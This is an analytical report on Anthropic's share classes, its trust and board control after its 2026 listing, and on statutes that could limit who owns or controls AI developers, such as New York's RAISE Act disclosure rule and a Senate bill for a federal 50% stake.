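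Deadlocks should be rare while all seven founders remain, because one side of a yes-or-no question will have at least four votes unless someone abstains. They become more likely with six or four founders. With three, any two could direct the majority of the general vote, and those two might be Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings.

Class F ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote, but they would still elect only three directors. Class T has no end date, so the trust would keep its four seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and that the trust will run it afterward.

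Anthropic has also prepared for a hostile buyer after Class F ends. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article carried by KSL. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause. If each group included one of the three seats that stockholders fill, a buyer with most of the Class A shares would need three annual elections to win all three, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority.

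### Palantir's version

The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* linked Anthropic's plan for a special founder share to Palantir, a data analysis company that listed in 2020. The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) likewise described the plan as modeled on Palantir's separation of votes from economic interest.

Palantir also has Class F stock, which its three founders control through a voting trust. The stock normally carries however many votes it takes to bring the founders' total to 49.999999%, as long as they together hold at least 100 million shares. They could lose if every other stockholder voted against them, but in practice some stockholders never vote. Anthropic's founders get 50.1% of the votes from Class F alone and can add the votes of their Class A shares, so they do not depend on low turnout.

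The companies differ more in how they choose directors. Palantir's founders can elect the whole board, and no outside trust picks a majority of it, while Anthropic's founders can fill only three of seven seats. Anthropic's founders have slightly more power than Palantir's over stockholder proposals but much less over the board, which normally makes decisions about strategy and safety.

### Who could now override the trust

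Before the listing, holders of 85% of the voting shares could amend the trust's rights, according to the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained. Stockholders could also amend those rights through three separate votes, two of them by holders of preferred stock. Anthropic's five current share classes include no preferred stock, so the three-vote route cannot have survived in its old form. If the 85% threshold survives, in the charter or in the trust agreement, its effect depends on whether Class F shares count toward it.

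| Votes that count | If the founders oppose an override | If the founders support it |
|---|---|---|
| Class F and Class A | Impossible, since everyone else has only 42.9% | The founders need about 65% of everyone else's votes |
| Class A alone | Almost every other holder must support it | The founders need about 83% of everyone else's votes |

Outside investors could not reach 85% without the founders in the first case, and almost certainly could not in the second. If only Class A counted, however, the founders would lose most of their blocking power by giving away their stock. If they gave away 80% of it, opponents of the trust would need about 87% of the votes the founders did not hold. Even that would be hard to reach in a listed company, because many small stockholders do not vote.

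The new charter may provide another way to overrule the trust, since Mowshowitz writes that the founders and employees can do so together. Class E seems to exist for such votes, since Popular AI says employees vote on "specified protections." Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, which is consistent with a rule requiring at least two groups to consent.

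If Mowshowitz is right, the power to override the trust has moved from investors to founders and employees. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, though it had not removed the underlying tension. They attributed the difference to the investors' "kill switch" against unreasonable trustees. Founders could use an override for the same purpose, but two of them are the chief executive and the president, whose work the trust's directors oversee. An override by founders and employees would protect investors only when insiders and investors wanted the same thing.

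The founders might also try to restrict the trust through the bylaws, which shareholders with a majority of the votes can usually amend. Magnum used a new bylaw on length of service to disqualify directors at Ben & Jerry's. A bylaw cannot contradict the charter, so the trust is safe from this tactic only if Anthropic's charter clearly protects the trust's choice of directors.

### A dispute over the designated director

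The trust has less freedom over one of its four seats than over the other three, because electing this designated director requires an additional approval (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026). In September, Business Standard reported that Anthropic planned to give employees stock that would break ties on some corporate issues (*Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO*, 2026). This stock could plausibly be used to resolve a disagreement over the designated seat.

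Suppose the board is deciding whether to delay a model's release for six months. The three directors elected in the general vote want to release it, and three of the trust's directors want to wait. The designated director votes for release, so the board approves it 4–3. The trustees decide to replace that director with someone who favors the delay. The board's nominating committee objects, and the question goes to the employees.

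If the employees support the trust, the new director joins the board and the delay wins 4–3. If they support the committee, the old director stays and the release goes ahead. Either way, the trust would have elected four of the seven directors but would fully control only three seats, the same number as the founders. The employees would in effect have decided whether to delay the model.

Employees know more about the model than most trustees could learn in a few meetings, and some may have worked on the tests that caused the alarm. They could stop the trust from making an ill-informed choice or the committee from protecting a director who always agrees with management. But many also own ordinary shares, and a delay could reduce their value. Management decides whom to hire and dismiss, so over time it influences who can vote. At OpenAI in 2023, most employees backed the chief executive against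 the board that had dismissed him.

The nominating committee is not independent of the founders either. Nasdaq allows a company to put insiders on this committee if it is a "controlled company", meaning that one holder has most of the votes for directors. KSL reports that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power and has used the exemption to seat Daniela Amodei. She is an executive, so she helps vet the directors who oversee her.

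The same committee receives advance notice when the trustees choose a new trustee. The notice gives the company time to object before the choice is final, but it does not give the committee a veto. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

### Who decides on a release

The trust could elect four cautious directors and still have little influence over model releases if the board never votes on them. According to Popular AI, Anthropic states that the trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Executives normally decide how to build and release models, under the board's supervision. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that the board decide on dangerous releases.

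In October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience with products that need safety tests before sale may be useful here. But the committee can act on a risk only if it learns of it before the release.

Frazier described relying on five trustees for such consequential decisions as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." He also pointed out that the founders took part in choosing the first trustees. That could help preserve the mission, or it could make the trustees less independent. Shah, the trust's chair, is the only original trustee who remains, but the original trustees or their successors chose all the later ones.

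*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) summarizes a podcast in which Frazier and Roberto Tallarita discussed the filing, including what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. In earlier work, Tallarita argued that a company with a serious social purpose must restrain its executives as well as its investors, which suggests one answer. Class F restrains investors but strengthens the founders, several of whom run the company. By that standard, the trust matters more after the listing than before it, because no other stockholder can outvote the founders.

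Anthropic's arrangement protects cautious founders. If they and the trust both want a delay, investors cannot force a release by voting. If the founders want a delay but the trust's four directors do not, those directors can outvote the other three, although they would then need executives who opposed the release to carry it out. The hardest case is when the founders want to release a model that the trustees think is dangerous. Class T gives the trustees the votes to stop it if they learn of the danger in time, keep control of the designated seat and are not overridden.

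### What Anthropic raised

Anthropic and some existing stockholders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each in the main offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Seven companies also bought 313.25 million non-voting Class N shares privately at the same price, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*.

| Part of the sale | Amount |
|---|---|
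| Main public offering | About $81 billion |
| Private sale to seven companies | $26 billion |
| Total, including extra shares that the underwriters could buy | Nearly $120 billion |
| Anthropic's estimate of what it will keep | About $117 billion |

The difference between the last two amounts consists of fees, expenses and about $2 billion that went to existing stockholders.

The private buyers were Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. Google and NVIDIA each bought about $10 billion of stock. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. After the sale, Google owned 13.4% of the company. Amazon, which did not take part, owned 14.6% through earlier investments, including notes that converted into shares at the listing.

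Google had already offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more in financing, subject to conditions, and its $10 billion purchase halved that offer. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and the $2.5 billion it paid in November counts toward that amount. Zinner calculates that the two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. Anthropic gained some independence because it no longer has to meet the suppliers' conditions to get that money.

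Suppliers with non-voting shares still have rights under their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent on equipment. Broadcom supplies computing equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money for the rent, and now owns about $1 billion of its stock. If Anthropic ran short of cash, Broadcom would have more influence as a supplier and lender than a holder of $1 billion in Class A shares would have by voting. Zinner notes that nothing so far shows a supplier using such contract rights to pressure Anthropic.

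Anthropic seems unlikely to run short of cash soon. Mowshowitz estimated from the October filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, and the November sales added about $117 billion. About $70.7 billion in payments is due in the year to September 2027. But Anthropic's total commitments are roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it will need either very large revenue or more outside money. Its founders can issue new shares without losing their majority, but that majority doesn't give them power over whether lenders extend loans or suppliers deliver chips.

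Tallarita argued that AI companies need so much capital that investors will demand control rights. In this offering, public investors supplied the largest part of the money and received almost no control. His argument fits the suppliers better, since they accepted non-voting shares but already had enforceable contracts.

### Why the price cannot measure a governance discount

A governance discount is the amount investors take off a share's price because the share gives them weak rights. Nobody can observe what Anthropic's shares would have sold for on ordinary terms, but if its structure lowered the price by 5%, they would have sold for about $87.40 each and the main offering would have raised about $4.3 billion more.

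The share price has moved far more than 5% since the offering, under the same charter.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with the offering |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, close | About $97 | +17% |
| November 20, close | $88.91 | +7% |
| Within a week of listing | Below $83 | Negative |
| December 4 | About $120 | About +45% |

The third row comes from Thomas Terrats's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) in Fortune, and the last from the same magazine's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value changed by hundreds of billions of dollars within about two weeks. A discount of 5%, or even 15%, would be impossible to detect among changes of that size.

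The first-day rise also does not show whether the founders' votes and the trust affected what investors were willing to pay. It suggests that investors would have paid more than $83 despite both, but new listings often rise on their first day whatever their share structure. The underwriters may also have set a low price partly because they worried about how buyers would react to an unusual charter.

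The seven companies paid Anthropic $83 for a share without a vote, and the public paid the same price for a share with one. The equal prices are very weak evidence of what investors would pay for votes that could actually choose a board. A Class A vote can rarely change a result while the founders agree, so buyers had little reason to pay extra for it. The seven companies also knew that their shares would generally gain votes on a sale to an outsider, and most of them had a business relationship to protect.

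Different parts of the structure may also have opposite effects on the price. Investors may value founder control at a young company, as the studies of dual-class listings suggest, but dislike a trust that could give up profit for safety. If founder control raised the price by 8% and the trust lowered it by 8%, governance would appear to have no effect on the price, even though the trust had made capital more expensive.

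Better evidence may come from sudden news about the structure. If the trust forced an expensive delay, or if the founders and employees removed its powers, researchers could compare Anthropic's share price with those of similar companies over the next few days. They could do the same when Class F ends. These comparisons would at least separate the effect of a governance change from general demand for AI shares.

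A listing by OpenAI would provide a rough comparison sooner. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure kept it from listing at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised if it asked the attorneys general to modify their October 2025 agreement. Anthropic's offering makes such a request harder to justify, since Anthropic's buyers also accepted a board majority they could not elect. OpenAI could reply that its buyers would have to accept a greater limit on their influence, because its directors must ignore stockholders' financial interests in safety decisions, while Anthropic's directors may weigh them.

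## Statutes that would limit ownership or control of AI developers directly

Anthropic set up its share classes in its charter, and the people who hold power under the charter can agree to change it. A statute could set limits that a developer's owners could not waive. New York has passed a law that makes large AI developers disclose some of their owners, and a bill in the US Senate would give the public a half stake in every large AI company. Most of the options between disclosure and public ownership exist only in other industries or in voluntary agreements.

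| Option | Status for AI developers, December 2026 | Example elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of owners | Law in New York from January 2027 | Federal reports on large stakes in listed companies |
| Required independent directors | Voluntary agreements, such as OpenAI's with California | US mutual funds |
| Caps on votes or ownership | Part of one Senate bill | Banks, law firms, medical practices |
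| Asset lock | No AI statute | Britain's community interest companies |
| Golden share | Private versions only, such as the Anthropic trust's Class T share | US Steel |
| Public equity stake | One Senate bill, and talks about voluntary stakes | Intel |

### New York's disclosure rule

New York State's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must name certain owners. A private developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. A publicly traded developer has to name only owners of 50% or more. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* reproduces the rule.

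Anthropic would probably have no one to name, since Amazon and Google together own only about 28% of it. Federal securities rules require holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares to disclose their stakes, but Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic have no votes. The New York rule will reveal more about OpenAI while OpenAI stays private. It does not require any developer to disclose vetoes, observer seats or computing contracts, which have given investors much of their influence.

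Disclosure should have almost no effect on fundraising, and it gives officials no say in the company. A developer cannot avoid it by moving its headquarters, because the act covers any model developed, deployed or operated in New York. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the rule covers.

### Independent directors

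US law requires at least 40% of a mutual fund's directors to be independent of the firm that manages the fund. A similar rule would require little change from AI developers, since most listed companies already have a majority of independent directors. But directors who are independent of management may still depend on investors. If investors with 55% of the votes choose the independent directors, they can pick people who favor releasing a model early.

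Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, also thinks governance rules have put too much weight on directors' independence and too little on their expertise. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) reports that the chief executive is the only non-independent director at 65% of S&P 500 companies. He recommends that boards set up a committee for the main risks of their industry and that directors see for themselves how the company's AI works. A statute could require such a committee, but it could hardly make directors curious about the AI.

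### Limits on who may own or control a company

US bank law has one of the most developed tests of control. Under the Bank Holding Company Act, a company needs the Federal Reserve's approval to control a bank, and must then largely stay out of other businesses. It has control if it holds 25% of any class of voting shares, can choose most of the directors or has a controlling influence in practice. A 2020 Federal Reserve rule presumes control at much lower levels when an investor has other ties to the bank. For example, an investor with 5% of the votes may count as controlling a bank if it can veto major decisions or accounts for a large part of the bank's business.

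An AI statute modeled on the banking rule could take account of vetoes and supply contracts, which a simple cap on votes would miss. But if legislators copied the banking thresholds, the statute would probably not restrict the largest AI investors. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, and the banking rule presumes control from equity alone only when an investor holds at least a third of the total. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the recapitalization, which is below that threshold.

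A stricter cap that barred cloud companies from owning more than 5% of a developer would force Amazon and Google to sell about 18% of Anthropic, worth roughly $270 billion at the offering price. Those shares would generally gain votes when sold to outsiders, so the cap would create more voting investors. Anthropic would also lose two buyers for its future share issues.

Law firms are an example of an ownership ban in an industry that needs little capital. Almost every US state bars non-lawyers from owning law firms, so that investors cannot press lawyers to put profit ahead of clients. Arizona's Supreme Court dropped the ban in 2021 and now licenses firms with outside owners. It requires each of these firms to have a compliance lawyer, so it regulates how they behave instead of who owns them.

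Investors can get around a ban on ownership by using contracts to control a business, as some have done with medical practices. Many states do not let ordinary companies own medical practices or employ doctors. Private equity firms often let a doctor own the practice on paper while their own management company runs its staff, premises and finances under long contracts. Oregon restricted such contracts in 2025. A cap on ownership of AI developers would encourage investors to do the same, and cloud companies already have contracts with developers that they could use this way.

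### Evidence from nursing homes

Some of the best evidence that the type of owner can affect safety comes from US nursing homes. In a 2021 working paper, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?*, the economists Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta studied homes that private equity firms had bought. Comparing death rates directly could mislead, because these homes might attract sicker patients. The economists instead compared patients who lived closer to a private equity home with patients who lived closer to another kind. People tend to choose a nearby home, but the distance should not affect their health.

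They estimated that going to a private equity home caused about 17 additional deaths per 1,000 short-stay patients, during the stay or in the 90 days after it. This was a 10% increase, or about 20,000 additional deaths over the 12 years they studied. Nursing staff levels fell at the homes, and the cost to taxpayers rose.

Customers of both nursing homes and AI developers cannot easily judge how safe the service is, so an owner can cut spending on safety without losing customers. But the private equity firms took full control of the nursing homes, often with a lot of borrowed money, whereas most investors in AI developers hold minority stakes. There are also too few leading AI developers for a study of this kind, and no one has a count of the harm their models cause. The study is good evidence that owners can change how safely a company operates, but it does not show that a cap on minority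 stakes would make AI safer.

### Asset locks

An asset lock is a legal bar on paying out a company's assets or profits to its owners beyond a set limit. Britain's community interest companies have had one since 2005. These companies can sell shares to investors but can pay out at most 35% of distributable profits as dividends. If a company closes, shareholders get back at most what they paid in for their shares, and the rest goes to a charity or another company with an asset lock. A public regulator can remove their directors.

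An AI developer with this form and $10 billion in distributable profits could pay shareholders $3.5 billion and would have to keep the other $6.5 billion or spend it on its purpose. An investor hoping for a hundredfold gain on resale would have little reason to buy, because no later owner could take out the retained wealth. The limit is in some ways tighter than OpenAI's old profit caps, which did not affect investors until their returns were very large.

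In 2025 Germany's governing parties promised a new form of company with locked assets. The academics and entrepreneurs behind the idea want to let owners run a company and pass it on to chosen successors, but not take out its wealth. Investors could still lend to such a company or buy a limited share of its profits.

Shareholders of a community interest company still elect its directors despite the asset lock, so they could insist on an early release, though they would gain less from it. A lock creates little risk of political control unless the regulator has wide discretion. A more serious problem is that a developer could choose a different legal form or another country before it accepted the lock. Britain and Germany make the form optional, and a compulsory lock in one country would probably send new AI developers elsewhere.

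### Golden shares

A golden share is a single share that carries a veto over specified decisions. In June 2025 President Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel on condition that the US government received one. The share has no claim on profits, but it lets the president stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production or jobs abroad, or cutting promised investment, among other things. Three months later, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, reportedly after the commerce secretary threatened to use the veto.

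Nippon's purchase of U.S. Steel shows that a government can use a golden share quickly, and for a purpose voters care about. It does not show what a buyer would pay for a company that already had a golden share, because Nippon paid the $55 a share it had agreed to in 2023, before anyone had proposed the veto. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the center-right think tank American Action Forum, treats the U.S. Steel share as the first of a series of federal stakes in more than a dozen companies. According to Jackson's *Of Golden Shares and Godwin's Law* (2026), the administration held stakes in several dozen companies besides U.S. Steel and Intel by October 2026.

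A statute could limit the government's veto over an AI developer to decisions to release a model that had failed safety tests, sell the company or move it abroad. The government could then block relocation directly, and investors would keep their profits and most of their votes. But a president could also refuse consent to a sale until the developer offered the military better terms, or approve the release of a dangerous model to help a political ally. In China, a state fund bought 1% of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2021 and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats.

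R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* (2026) calls the history of government equity in technology troubled. EU law also limits golden shares. The EU's top court has struck down several, including Britain's in the airport operator BAA in 2003, for deterring investors from other member states. A government would probably have to show that public security required a golden share's veto and that the veto went no further than necessary.

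A statute could give the share to a trust instead of a government. Anthropic's charter already gives its trust a similar share, but that share elects directors and carries few vetoes. A statutory version would protect the trust from founders and investors, but someone would still have to appoint the trustees. If the president or Congress appointed them, much of the political risk would return.

### Voluntary public stakes

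In mid-2026 OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The talks were very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that the plan would also have included Google, Meta and Anthropic, none of which had indicated that it would take part, and that the offer came days after Washington had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Trump liked the general idea and told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Cappelletti and Kim, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public ownership*, 2026).

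Trump's officials disagreed about what to do with a stake. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly wanted a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund), while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares for Trump Accounts, the government's savings accounts for children, according to Fortune (2026).

Critics worry most about a conflict of interest. Axios pointed out that the government would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* quotes Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, who says the government cannot stay neutral toward companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them.

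A 5% government stake would create a real conflict of interest, but one that is easy to exaggerate. The government already gains when AI developers make money, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits through corporate income tax. But that tax applies to every company, whereas owning part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic would give the government a reason to favor OpenAI. Once the company's shares were publicly traded, the stake would also have a daily market price, so officials who delayed a model would have a visible loss to explain.

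Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which forms of public ownership spread AI's gains and which strengthen oversight. A 5% stake without special rights would spread the gains but not strengthen oversight. At OpenAI's 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the stake would be worth about $43 billion, but the foundation would still choose the directors. The stake would also do little harm to OpenAI's fundraising, since other owners would give up only one-twentieth of their holdings.

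### The Senate bill for a 50% stake

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI models, data centers, chips for AI or advanced robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to a federal fund until the fund held half of every class of stock, whatever the company's charter said. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, as American Action Forum explains, so a stockholder with 10% would be left with 5%. A company that issued too few shares would owe a penalty in shares, calculated as if the tax rate were 60%.

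Sanders had no official cosponsors when he introduced the bill, and Roll Call (2026) called it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Altman told Sanders that he supported public ownership, but not at 50%. Even so, the bill is the most complete draft of a law that would take control of AI developers away from their current owners.

The fund would receive half of every share class, including the classes that exist to protect a mission, which may surprise supporters. At Anthropic, it would get a second Class T share and a second Class F share. If the two shares in each class split that class's votes equally, the general vote would change as follows.

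| Holder | Anthropic's general vote now | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Federal fund | – | 50% |
| Founders | 57.1% | 28.6% |
| Everyone else | 42.9% | 21.4% |

With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any proposal but could not pass one alone. In practice it would usually win, because turnout is rarely complete. The trust would lose its sole power over four board seats, since it and the fund would each hold half of Class T. The OpenAI Foundation would also lose its sole power to appoint OpenAI's directors.

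The bill would also require AI companies to separate from all other businesses within 90 days. A developer could not share a director with a company outside AI, so Vas Narasimhan could not both run Novartis and sit on Anthropic's board. The nine people on both OpenAI boards would probably have to choose one. No AI company could be held by an entity engaged in any other business. The bill does not define "held," but a literal reading would force Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and perhaps pension funds, to sell their stakes.

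#### What the bill would do to fundraising

After the first transfer, a company would owe the fund one free share for every new share it issued, including shares for employees. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion, with a billion shares, raises $10 billion. To give new investors shares worth what they paid, it would have to sell them about 111 million shares at $90 each and give the fund another 111 million.

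| Value of holdings | Before the sale | After an ordinary sale | After a sale under the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing private owners | $50 billion | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| Federal fund | $50 billion | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| New investors | – | $10 billion | $10 billion |

Existing private owners would lose $5 billion for every $10 billion the company raised. Loans would not trigger the tax, so developers would borrow more, and lenders would gain the influence that stockholders had lost. Because AI developers spend so much on computing, this may be a bigger problem for them than the original 50% transfer.

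#### Who would control the fund

Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint them, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms. They could not own a stake in an AI company, or work for one in the five years after leaving. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct, though the Trump administration has challenged similar protections at other agencies.

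These safeguards are stronger than those of a golden share held by the president, but a party that held the White House and both chambers would still control every list. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, and the bill does not rank these goals. Their representatives could put any of these goals ahead of profit without fear of a lawsuit. For example, a representative could delay a model because it was dangerous or because it threatened jobs in an important state.

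The fund would also have an incentive to favor high share prices. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give everyone in the country more than $1,000. If a safety delay reduced the fund's value by 3%, the payout would fall by about $30 a person. Voters would notice the drop, though they might accept it. AI developers that reinvest their cash also pay little in dividends, so Congress might press them to pay more or press the fund to sell shares.

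American Action Forum fears that one owner in every boardroom would make rival companies act alike. It overstates the law in calling common ownership generally illegal, since the law it cites bans shared directors, and large investment funds routinely own shares in competitors. The bill forbids the commission from voting its shares in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct. That ban may be a drawback for safety. A fund with half the votes at every leading developer could get them all to slow down together, which no developer could arrange alone, but the ban might make that illegal.

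*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook the "civic dividends." Sanders similarly argues that the public should be able to slow AI down. This is the best argument for the bill because it treats political control as the aim, and the founders and investors who now make the decisions don't answer to voters.

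#### Moving abroad

Under the bill, a developer could not escape just by merging into a foreign company. US tax law would treat the foreign company as American if the developer's old stockholders owned more than half of it. It would do the same if managers ran the group mainly from the United States and at least a quarter of the group's staff, pay, assets or income were there. A group with substantial business in its new home country would be exempt. The rule could not stop researchers from leaving to found a new company in London or Abu Dhabi, and they would have a strong reason to go before their employer's receipts reached $200 million.

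### Rules on conduct, whoever owns the company

Strine favors rules on what companies do. He accepts that large investors push managers toward short-term profit, but expects outside rules to restrain both investors and managers. He argues that stockholders often take out more than they put in, while the company never pays for all the harm its products cause. He would initially make companies strictly liable for harm from AI, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. If a company could not pay, liability would pass up the chain of ownership to a parent company that could, and as a last resort to individual investors.

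Suppose releasing a model six months early would earn a developer $3 billion but carry a 5% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society would be better off waiting. But a developer worth only $50 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $2.5 billion and its investors would gain from an early release. If investors had to pay the rest of the damages, they would want to wait, and taking away their votes would be unnecessary.

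Investors would demand higher returns for taking on that risk, and many would refuse to buy shares that could cost them more than they had invested. And liability doesn't deter well when the harm might exceed everything the owners have. Strine also worries that small countries will attract AI companies by offering to shield their investors from liability, and he wants wealthy democracies to agree on common rules.

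In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposes laws that would apply before any harm occurred. They would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. His plan would leave his own control of Anthropic intact, so he has an interest in preferring it to a law like Sanders's.

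Amodei's approach has a major advantage over any limit on one company's investors because it would also bind competitors. If investors with 55% of the votes replaced a cautious board, the new directors would face the same tests and waiting period. Investors would also have less reason to replace the board, because a rival could not take the market during the delay. Developers would lose some revenue but could raise money on ordinary terms.

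Conduct rules also carry a risk of political control, because an official who can block training could misuse that power. But a statute can require the official to publish reasons and can allow an appeal to a court, whereas a stockholder can usually vote its shares without explaining why. A conduct rule can also apply to any model sold in a jurisdiction, as New York's does, so a company can't avoid it by moving its legal home. A developer could still train its models abroad, and the government would then have to rely on foreign regulators or on testing models before they are sold.

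The case for ownership rules is that regulators cannot see many of the decisions that owners can influence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release is the last of perhaps hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor. Directors and managers make or supervise those decisions, so anyone who can dismiss these people has some influence over all of the decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with a milder measure, asking each developer to publish who can stop a model and whether anyone has ever done so. They would leave contracts and laws that give an outsider the power to stop a model until later.

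The RAISE Act already combines a little of both approaches. A large developer must name some of its owners, publish and follow a safety plan, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue under the act, and a fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.
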